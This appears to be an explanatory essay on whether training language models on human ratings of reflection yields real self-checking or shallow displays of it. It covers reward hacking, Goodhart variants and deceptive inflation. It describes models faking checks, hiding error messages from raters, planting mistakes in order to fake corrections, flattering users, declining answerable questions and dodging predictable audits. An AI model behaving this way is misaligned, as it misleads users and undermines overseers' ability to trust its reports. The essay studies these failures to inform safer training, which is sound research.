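# Can models learn shallow reflection that satisfies human raters?

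## Reflection, ratings and Goodhart's law

Companies train the large language models behind chat assistants partly on people's judgements of what the models write. People can judge reflection, meaning whether a model expresses doubt about its answers, checks its work and states its limits. Training on these judgements could produce a model that checks its work better, or one that uses the phrases of a careful thinker without doing any checking.

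Suppose two models multiply 17 by 24, both answer 398, and both then write "let me double-check that". One redoes the calculation in parts, 340 plus 68, gets 408 and corrects itself. The other repeats that 17 times 24 is 398 and adds that it is now confident. A rater (a person who scores or compares model outputs) with forty more replies to score does not redo the calculation and gives both models four out of five for self-checking. Training on those scores would reward the two replies equally.

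### Monitoring and control

Psychologists use the word metacognition for judging one's own thinking and changing course based on that judgement. Several recent studies of language models take their account of it from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a word or searching for a name, and the meta-level holds a model of how the work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down that starts, continues, stops or changes the work. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Control brings back no information of its own, so good control depends on monitoring. Monitoring can happen without control, as when a student knows that a method is failing but carries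 on with it.

People are often bad at judging their own thinking. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students were told to study each item until they were sure they could recall it, but they later recalled 49 percent of the items. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes a related error, in which an answer seems right to people reasoning in a hurry because it came easily. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument that researchers have to check against performance.

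Language models require at least as much caution. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report the view that apparent self-assessment in these models merely reproduces patterns in their training text, and they consider the question open. They also warn against calling simple reflection metacognition. For every finding in the area, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks what exactly the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the model uses the result to control what it does next.

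For a language model, monitoring means that some signal differs between its right and wrong answers. Control means that its behaviour changes with that signal, whether it tries again, withdraws the answer, asks for help or spends more effort. Researchers can look for both in the model's text, in what it does with its answers, and in its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

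In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely they were to know the answer before each problem, and how likely their answer was to be right afterwards. Accuracy was higher where the estimates were higher, so the models monitored themselves to a useful degree. But they did not act on these estimates, since the length of their chain of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) did not consistently rise or fall with either one.

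Cao and colleagues then gave control to a small external classifier, fitted to 100 separate problems, which used the two numbers to decide whether to accept an answer or request another attempt. On 1,859 questions in science, code and image reasoning, this raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3 to 56.9 percent. Some of that gain must come from the extra attempts, since the model now averaged 2.4 per question. But making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7 percent, at nearly twice the cost, so the self-assessments did contain some information about where another attempt would help.

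What a model does with its answers is evidence that depends less on wording. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 test items and, after they answered, offered them the choice to keep or withdraw the answer. His main measure is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest delta, at 39.4 percentage points on average. Five models kept at least 95 percent of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, withdrew 91 to 99 percent, although on four of the tasks all its scored answers were correct. Doubting nearly every answer does not help a user find the errors, though the user might take it for humility. Cacioli reads the five confident models' results as consistent with monitoring without control, but a delta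 near zero is equally consistent with no monitoring at all. Each model took the battery only once, so the exact figures may shift on a second run. Neither this study nor the one by Cao and colleagues used human raters or trained a language model.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review studies in which these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence that models put into words. So a model can carry information about its errors that its text leaves out. Researchers can run a further test by changing a model's activations. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned from labelled examples to predict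 which of their internal beliefs was dominant, and their predictions shifted when the researchers altered the activations. The predictions should not have shifted if the models were relying only on surface patterns in the question, so this is preliminary evidence of monitoring. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the word "control" only for cases where a model changes an internal state rather than describes it.

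### Working reflection and shallow reflection

Here, reflection means text in which a language model assesses, doubts, checks or revises its own reasoning or answer. This definition covers only wording, as do some measurements. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as reflective if it contains an expression such as "wait", "hold on" or "let me check". By that measure, the two replies about 17 times 24 score the same. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean better thinking. In one worked problem from that paper, one model made a sign error and fixed it with a reflective correction, while a differently trained model set up the physics correctly from the start, and both got the right speed.

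Working reflection tracks the model's real chance of error or improves what the model does next. Shallow reflection has the wording of self-assessment without doing either of these things.

"Tracks" can refer to sensitivity or calibration. Sensitivity is how much higher a model's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated model is right on three-quarters of the answers it gives with 75 percent confidence. A model that gives every answer with 75 percent confidence may be perfectly calibrated overall and still have no sensitivity, so its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

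To show that reflection improves a model's answers, a study has to compare it with simply retrying, because a second attempt helps even when the reflection before it contributes nothing. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models passed more items after reflecting on their failures. But about 85 percent of the reflection attempts repeated the original kind of failure, and the study found no statistical difference between a bare instruction to retry and two of its reflective prompts.

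Shallow reflection resembles deliberate deception, in which a model represents the truth but writes something else in order to mislead. Shallow reflection requires no such intent, because training makes a model write a phrase more often if that phrase earned higher scores.

Researchers call a reasoning text unfaithful when it misreports what caused the answer. For instance, a model may copy the answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a derivation as if that had produced it. Unfaithful text and shallow reflection often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a model checks a faulty multiplication by repeating it, and reports doing so, the report is accurate but the check is worthless. A model may also express doubt on just the questions it is likely to get wrong, but invent its reasons for the doubt. This reflection is still useful because a user who heeds the doubt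 will avoid errors.

An honest check that finds nothing is the hardest to tell from a shallow one, because on a single answer the two can match word for word. Most of a good model's answers are right, and a check should leave those unchanged, so only the wrong answers can show whether the checking works. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved 963 of 1,000 sampled problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, so nearly every check on that sample should have changed nothing.

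Chen and colleagues studied the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write after reaching a first answer. The models were bad at correcting wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five, all by fixing the format, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning.

The same researchers then took 62 cases in which the models had failed to correct themselves, cut the text off after the wrong answer, and prompted the models to reflect in more depth on why the attempt failed, what would have followed from a different choice, and how to change strategy. The models now got 43 of the 62 right. This suggests that they could correct errors but did not use that ability when they double-checked spontaneously. However, all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the trial does not measure how often the same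 prompting would lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. Asking the models to explain a failure may also have signaled to them that their answers were wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that adding more error-fixing reflections to the training data did not make models better at fixing wrong answers.

### From a rating to a trained model

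Chen and colleagues used experts and a language model to sort reasoning steps by type. They did not score how good the reflection looked or train a model on the labels. Such scores could enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly with a grader fitted to human ratings.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classic version of the procedure. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on responses that people wrote. Raters then see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one.

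People cannot read every output that training generates. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the raters' choices. This is a learned grader, meaning a model that does the scoring: it takes in a prompt and a response and, as *OpenRLHF* (2024) puts it, outputs "a scalar reward", a single number. The usual way to connect the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

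The formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time if A scores one point higher, and half the time if the scores are equal. Hurried ratings of the two replies about 17 times 24 would push the gap between their scores towards zero.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give, training maximises

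average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The InstructGPT paper describes the penalty as a way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which happens when the language model learns to produce outputs that score well but are not good.

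The penalty depends on how far the model moves, whether towards checking or towards the phrases of checking. Adding a stock phrase also incurs little penalty. Suppose a model adds "let me double-check that" to 10 percent of its answers, and β is set at an illustrative 0.1. If the phrase adds 0.44 points to the score and changes nothing else, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to write it in 90 percent of answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.44 points corresponds to raters preferring the version with the phrase 61 times in 100, so a mild preference is enough to make the phrase a habit.

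The main alternative is outcome reward, in which the developer sets problems with checkable results and a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. The model is rewarded only for a correct result. In the multiplication example, the model that answers 408 gets the reward and the one that answers 398 does not, whatever either wrote before answering. Reflection therefore increases reward only when it leads to more right answers. However, an idle double-check after a right answer does not reduce the reward, so outcome reward does little to remove it. As Wang and colleagues point out, a sound derivation and a correct guess with made-up working get the same reward. The method also needs a checker, which essays and advice do not have. Process reward models, which are learned graders that score each step of a reasoning text, are another option. DeepSeek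 trained R1's mathematical reasoning largely on outcome rewards, so raters who like reflective wording are unlikely to be the source of R1's empty double-checks, and shallow reflection must have causes besides human ratings.

### The proxy and the true measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they optimise it. Wang and colleagues state the idea for language models in terms of a true measure and a proxy. The true measure is what the developers want, but they cannot observe it directly during training, so they train the model to raise a proxy score instead. Early in training the two usually rise together, because ordinary outputs that score well tend to be good. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the grader, and the scores of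 these outputs can depend mostly on superficial marks of quality.

Training reflection on human ratings involves two proxies. The reward model stands in for the raters, and the raters' scores stand in for working reflection. The KL penalty addresses the gap between the reward model and the raters but does little about the gap between the raters and the truth. If raters score the 398 reply and the 408 reply alike, a reward model that predicts their scores perfectly will also score them alike, and ten times as many ratings of the same kind would only make its predictions more certain.

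Raters may also be biased against reflective wording. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because people prefer answers without it and developers train models to match those preferences. Ratings of general quality may therefore teach a model to omit expressions of uncertainty, while ratings of reflection could teach it to express doubts that it has no grounds for. In both cases, what the model writes about its errors would correspond less closely to the errors it makes.

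Goodhart's law can apply even when the true measure does not fall. Wang and colleagues cite a strict definition of reward hacking, under which optimising the proxy must make the true result worse, but shallow reflection could do harm without meeting that definition. A model's checking might improve slightly while its appearance of checking improves a great deal, and users who judge by the appearance would trust the model more than they should.

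An experiment could test whether training on ratings of reflection raises the ratings faster than it raises error-tracking and correction. Researchers would measure all three on fresh problems with known answers, before and after the training. Error-tracking could be the withdraw delta, and correction could be the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes, minus the share of right ones that it spoils. These have different units from a rating, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as keeping pace. Some results would be clear anyway. If raters preferred the trained model's reflection in 70 comparisons out of 100, while its withdraw delta stayed at 15 points and it still fixed one wrong answer in ten, the training would have taught it shallow reflection. If the delta doubled and the model fixed four in ten, the training would have taught it real reflection.

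## When a rating rewards the look of reflection: a worked model

A small calculation can show when ratings would favour a model that only appears to check its work. It uses invented numbers, so it shows which conditions matter but not how often they hold.

### Two policies and one rater

Suppose a language model can follow two policies, or rules for responding to inputs, when it answers questions. Under both, its first answer is wrong with probability p = 0.3. Under policy R, for "real", it checks its work and corrects a share c = 0.6 of its errors, which leaves 12 percent of its final answers wrong. Under policy D, for "display", it writes a fluent check but never changes its answer, so 30 percent stay wrong.

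A rater gives each reply one point, or zero points if they notice that the final answer is wrong. They catch each remaining error with probability q. They also give D a bonus b for its cleaner text, since D never stops to admit a mistake. The average scores are:

score of R = 1 − 0.12q

score of D = 1 − 0.30q + b

R's advantage from checking is q·p·c, or 0.18q, so D earns more whenever b exceeds 0.18q.

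Let b be 0.05 points. Over 1,000 replies, a rater who catches one error in ten will catch 12 of R's 120 errors and 30 of D's 300. R gets 988 points, while D gets 970 plus a bonus of 50, or 1,020. A rater who catches nine errors in ten gives R 892 points and D 780. The scores are equal at about q = 0.28, so D wins if raters miss more than about 72% of the errors.

Training then turns the difference in scores into a difference in behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this rule as an idealised form of penalised reinforcement learning. It multiplies the odds of D over R by exp((b − 0.18q)/β):

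| Share of errors caught (q) | D's lead in score | Odds multiplied by, if β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.032 | 1.4 | about 25 |
| 0.9 | −0.112 | 0.33 | about 0.00001 |

Suppose the model starts by using R and D equally often. With q at 0.1 and β at 0.01, it ends up using D in 96 percent of its replies. Its average rating rises slightly, from 1.004 to 1.019, while the share of its final answers that are correct falls from 79 to 71 percent.

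### What decides the outcome

If b is zero, D never scores higher than R, however many errors the raters miss. A low q weakens the reward for real checking, but the rating favours D only when it includes a bonus for the display.

Such bonuses can arise by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists self-doubt, hedging and over-apologising among the habits of over-optimised early chat models. The bonus could also be negative if raters distrust a check that looks too smooth.

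The share of first answers that are wrong also matters. If only 5 percent are wrong, R's advantage is at most 0.03, even with a rater who catches every error, and a bonus of 0.05 outweighs it. Ratings collected on easy questions could therefore teach a model to display checks without doing them, and it might carry that habit over to hard questions, where real checking would matter more because there are more errors to fix. But raters will probably also find the errors on hard questions harder to catch.

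R's advantage also depends on whether the model can correct itself. If c is zero, any positive bonus favours D. The double-checks that Chen and colleagues studied corrected almost nothing and spoiled a few right answers. If a model's checks spoil a share s of its right answers, R's advantage becomes q × (p·c − (1 − p)·s). Spoiling one right answer in ten would cut the advantage from 0.18q to 0.11q. Teaching the model to correct errors first would make the same ratings safer, because ratings cannot reward a skill the model lacks.

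A given preference affects the model more when optimisation is stronger. At β = 0.1, D's lead in the careless-rater case hardly changes the model's behaviour, but at β = 0.01 it nearly eliminates real checking. Weakening optimisation is only a partial safeguard, because stronger optimisation also helps R when the ratings favour R.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result. In their set-up, the system being trained has full information, while the rater sees only observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater, whether or not that work is the best.

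Lang and colleagues define two errors for any sequence of events. The overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the rater.
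- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse.

Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

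Policy D fits the definition of deceptive inflation. When raters catch one error in ten, D's average score is 1.02 although only 70 percent of its answers are right, an overestimate of 0.32, compared with 0.108 for R. Switching from R to D raises both the overestimate and the score. This example fits the theorem only if q is the share of errors visible to the rater and the bonus comes from a mistaken belief that smooth checks indicate right answers. Despite the word "deceptive", the definition does not require the model to intend anything.

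Overjustification, by contrast, could occur if raters distrust any answer without a visible check. A model might then write out long, accurate checks of answers there was no reason to doubt. These would reassure readers but take up their time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting with an advisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

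They tested the theory in small simulations with a synthetic rater instead of people, and did not train a language model. In one simulation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. When no message appears, the rater may suspect a hidden failure or assume that the agent never attempted the installation. The agent learned to hide errors when the rater was not suspicious enough, and this stopped at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

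Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning procedure, which then found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. This required knowing those beliefs, and in some settings, even when they are known perfectly, several reward functions fit the ratings equally well.

### Four ways a rating can come apart from checking

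Lang and colleagues trace the problem to what raters can observe. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can fail under optimisation into four variants by mechanism, and each has a counterpart in ratings of reflection.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. A rating depends partly on the quality of the reflection and partly on luck, such as the rater's mood, so picking the highest-rated replies also favors lucky ones. If quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a reply rated two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. Using more raters per reply would reduce the problem. In this case, high ratings overstate quality, but higher-rated reflection is still better on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have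 heavier tails, meaning that extreme overratings are more common, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes a model beyond the range in which the measure was reliable. Ordinary replies with one visible check may be more accurate than those with none, and a reward model could learn from them to reward more checks. A model trained on that reward might then write ten checks per answer, a kind of reply the raters never saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the sharp change in behaviour appears only as optimisation increases.

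**Causal Goodhart** is the closest match to policy D. Being careful may lead people both to express doubt and to get more answers right, so expressions of doubt can go along with accuracy without causing it. Training that adds these expressions without making the model more careful raises the rating but leaves accuracy unchanged.

In **adversarial Goodhart**, an agent has different goals from the people using the measure. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly invented story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If raters gave extra points for visible corrections, a model could learn to make small mistakes on purpose, feign doubt about them and then fix them.

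### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how a proxy score diverges from a true score. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

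The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (A − B·log d)

A and B are constants that differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = A/(2B), and the gain falls to zero by d = A/B. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance.

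Gao and colleagues measured only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. They note that their experiment leaves out cases where labellers choose something that only appears to match their intent, as the raters in the worked model do when they prefer D.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true measure. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so penalising long reflections might not remove shallow ones.

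Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that the achievable gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the effect of the number of comparisons by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted curve fitted well. Over that 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40 percent. Collecting more ratings therefore lets developers optimise only a little further.

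In more recent experiments, the true score often levelled off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

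What the models learned depended on what each proxy rewarded. One proxy, built on Llama, gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 35 to 2 percent. This is close to policy D because the models learned to look diligent instead of answering. However, the ratings came from learned graders and did not target reflection.

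Those experiments also support separating the errors a rating misses from the bonuses it gives. Both proxies failed to penalise answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, but neither rewarded them. Training made behaviour that a proxy actively rewarded more common, but not these answers.

Training on real users' ratings has caused a related failure. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and validated almost anything users told it. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it, though expert testers said that it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case shows that training on user approval can produce bad behavior, but because users rated whole replies, it doesn't show that rating reflection has the same effect.

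### Objections to the worked model

Training might never find policy D. The formula for the odds describes an ideal end point and assumes that the model already follows D sometimes. If D starts with zero probability, multiplying leaves it at zero. The available policies also affect whether a proxy can be hacked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies that involve chance, only trivial proxies are unhackable, such as one that scores everything the same. Across a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms in a corrected version of the theorem, but nothing guarantees that human ratings are one of them. Training can probably reach D, since reasoning models already write empty double-checks.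 In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, reinforcement learning even developed a formatting strategy that did not appear when they only selected the highest-scoring replies from the starting model.

The example assumes that the model starts out using R and D equally, but it may instead strongly favour real checking. If it initially uses D once in 1,000 replies, multiplying the odds by 25 raises D to only about 2 percent. Halving β to 0.005 raises it to 38 percent, and at 0.002 D takes over almost completely. A good starting model therefore leaves room for some optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the same risk, in which the worst of three outputs starts at 2 percent but has the highest reward.

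A more damaging objection is that the model forces a choice between real checking and clean text. A third policy could check as well as R and write as smoothly as D. It would score 0.18q more than D, so raters who catch any errors at all would prefer it. When they catch one in ten, its lead is 0.018 points, enough at β = 0.01 to multiply its odds over D by about six. D can then win only if training fails to produce the third policy or if real checking loses points with raters. A visible correction reveals that the first answer was wrong, and if raters take off 0.02 points on average for that, D is ahead again.

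In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the system puts no more effort into the uncovered aspects than would be ideal, and usually less. The size of the shortfall depends on how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Applied to reflection, the result suggests that a model might check for the errors that raters notice and neglect the rest, because even raters who catch nine errors in ten give it no reason to look for the ones they miss.

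Raters may also learn, which would change both q and b. Someone who has seen many confident checks followed by wrong answers may stop rewarding such checks. In an extreme case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, a rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly gives feedback that is correct on average, even without seeing the work. Gao and colleagues calculate that several rounds of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model should reduce overoptimisation, though not the part due to noise. But new ratings help with D only if raters find out which answers were wrong. Otherwise they may give the same bonus in every round. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

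Developers could supply the missing knowledge by having experts check some of the replies. If ordinary raters catch 10 percent of errors and experts catch 90 percent, sending a random 22 percent of replies to experts raises the overall rate to the 28 percent at which R overtakes D. In the worked model, only the average score counts, so rare checks with heavy penalties would work just as well. They did not when Wang, Du and colleagues audited replies with their gold reward models. With the expected penalty held constant, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent improved the trained models' win rate by about four points, while rare audits with heavy penalties were barely better than no audits. When audits targeted suspicious replies, slightly more replies than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, an early sign that models can learn to avoid a check that follows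 a predictable rule.

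## Having people score reflection: the proposal and what raters can see

The audits in the worked model need experts who can tell which answers are wrong. But people bring advisers many questions whose answers no expert can judge this way, such as whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. One proposal for building wiser AI systems addresses such questions, partly by having people score a model's reflections on them.

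*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a revised version in 2026. Johnson and Karimi's colleagues on the paper include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who studies wise reasoning in people. It is an opinion article, so it offers arguments and designs but no trained model.

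### Wisdom as metacognition

Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves conflicting values with no common scale, because nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, or because it lies far outside anyone's experience. Object-level strategies provide possible answers, often through rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst-case scenario". Metacognitive strategies manage those rules by gathering the information a rule needs, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking whether the result makes sense. The scheme has the same two levels as Nelson and Narens's account of memory.

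One of their examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms (intellectual humility) and asks someone who may (perspective seeking). She then considers whether anything about this patient makes her colleague's expertise less useful (context adaptability), and finally accepts his view (epistemic deference). Her humility leads her to consult the colleague, whereas a doctor who said "I may be missing something" and carried on as before would be expressing humility without acting on it.

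The journal version distinguishes these skills from checking one's memory or reasoning on tasks with clear standards of accuracy. Existing tests of metacognition in language models mostly measure calibration, and Johnson and colleagues consider them well developed but too narrow for the problems of everyday life. However, measures such as the withdraw delta don't work for dilemmas with no agreed right answer, because researchers cannot count how often a model withdraws wrong answers.

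### How people would score a reflection

Psychologists already have tasks for measuring wise reasoning in people. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* describes interviews with 199 adults from a county in Michigan. They read three letters to the advice columnist "Dear Abby" about conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses, and an interviewer asked them how each relationship would develop. Johnson and colleagues write that raters in tasks of this type score the reflections on criteria fixed in advance.

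Intellectual humility is a typical criterion. The preprint defines it as awareness of what one does and does not know, with acknowledgement of uncertainty and one's own fallibility. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* uses a questionnaire whose example for humility is "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect". It also covers considering other people's perspectives, allowing for change, looking for a compromise, and viewing the conflict as an outsider would. People use the questionnaire to rate their own reasoning from 1 to 5, so it is not the raters' scheme, but *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* reports that researchers validated it against observers' scores.

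Suppose two models answer a letter from a woman whose brother wants another loan. Both write "I have heard only your side of this". One asks what the brother did with the last loan and makes its advice depend on the answer. The other tells her to refuse, as it would have done without that sentence. A rater who looks only for an acknowledgement of uncertainty would score them equally. A rater who also checks whether the advice fits the doubt would tell them apart, but would still miss a model that had learned to follow such sentences with cautious advice every time, even when the facts in the letter are clear.

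Johnson and colleagues would give models new, detailed variants of the dilemmas, since the published ones may be in their training data. They would also include dilemmas that AI agents could face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. People would score the answers, or learned graders could do so if their scores converged with people's. Such graders would make scoring cheap, but they would also share people's biases.

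Johnson and colleagues propose this scoring as a way to evaluate models and treat training as a separate matter. Still, a test can shape models even if nobody trains on it directly. A developer who builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest wisdom score has applied best-of-n selection to whole models. Johnson and colleagues also want developers to introduce such systems slowly because, they write, nothing replaces interaction with the real world.

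### Pleasing a judge for the wrong reasons

Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that training usually optimises a model's outputs rather than the reasoning behind them. This may indirectly favour sound strategies, but developers can rarely tell which strategies a model has learned, so "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". In the journal version, they add that such a system would often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise.

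They worry about good decisions that come from poor reasoning. A natural remedy is to reward the reasoning as well, but this could also train the model to write reflections that only look like good reasoning.

They suggest two ways to train models. Developers could first teach a model to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as humility, and then how to carry it out. Or they could ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when the combination is correct. Either way, they could judge the model by what a wise person would do, or by how acceptable its explanations for its choices are.

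Rewarding models for being humble in some cases and firm in others would stop the crudest displays of humility. Suppose half of the cases in a benchmark call for humility and half for a firm answer. A model that expresses doubt every time can get at most half of them right. To do better, it has to vary its doubt with the situation. But it might just learn to use humble phrases in answers about family quarrels and firm ones in answers about tax deadlines, without ever estimating what it knows about either. Somebody also has to decide which cases call for humility, and for intractable problems that again depends on human judgement.

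Scoring the acceptability of explanations comes closest to training on ratings of reflection. A judge who reads an explanation sees only what the model wrote about its choice. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite recent work suggesting that models make up accounts of their reasoning instead of reporting how they reasoned, even when prompts ask for metacognition.

They also describe a view of the human mind on which this matters less. On that view, people cannot observe their own reasons and instead infer them from what they did, often wrongly, but the explanations are still useful because, once spoken, they constrain what the person thinks and does next. If the same holds for language models, an invented explanation could still come to function as reflection. For example, a model that says it refused a risky request because it could not verify the user's identity might ask for identification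 the next time. A rater who sees only one explanation cannot check whether this happens, because the evidence is in the model's later behaviour.

Some of the proposal's ideas need no ratings. For example, a system could pause and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Developers would set that threshold based on how often the system had been wrong in the past, so fluent wording could not change it. But setting it requires questions with known answers, and the proposal is mainly about questions without them.

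Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that training may fail because current models lack the architecture for human-level metacognition. In the worked model, this is the case where any bonus for appearing to check favours a show of checking over actual checking.

### Why wisdom may be a harder target

Leong argues in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* that Goodhart's law does more damage when the target is wisdom. The essay, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, compares several ways of training an AI adviser, including a "direct approach" that uses human demonstrations and RLHF.

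His main reason is that wisdom is extremely hard for people to evaluate, partly because they disagree about what it is. Advice may also need testing in many situations over a long time, since a decision to leave a job may look brave after a month and rash after five years. A rater who scores the advice the same day doesn't have that evidence. Raters also bring assumptions to a situation without noticing them, which makes the resulting biases hard to remove from the criteria.

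Leong adds two problems that come from language. The wording of a question about wisdom is especially likely to reveal what the user already thinks, which makes it easy for a model to agree. Vague advice can also earn a high rating from someone who reads good sense into it, and training on that rating rewards the model for wisdom the rater supplied. In Leong's example, Adam rates a piece of advice as wise because he interprets it one way, but Bob interprets it in another reasonable way and does something very unwise.

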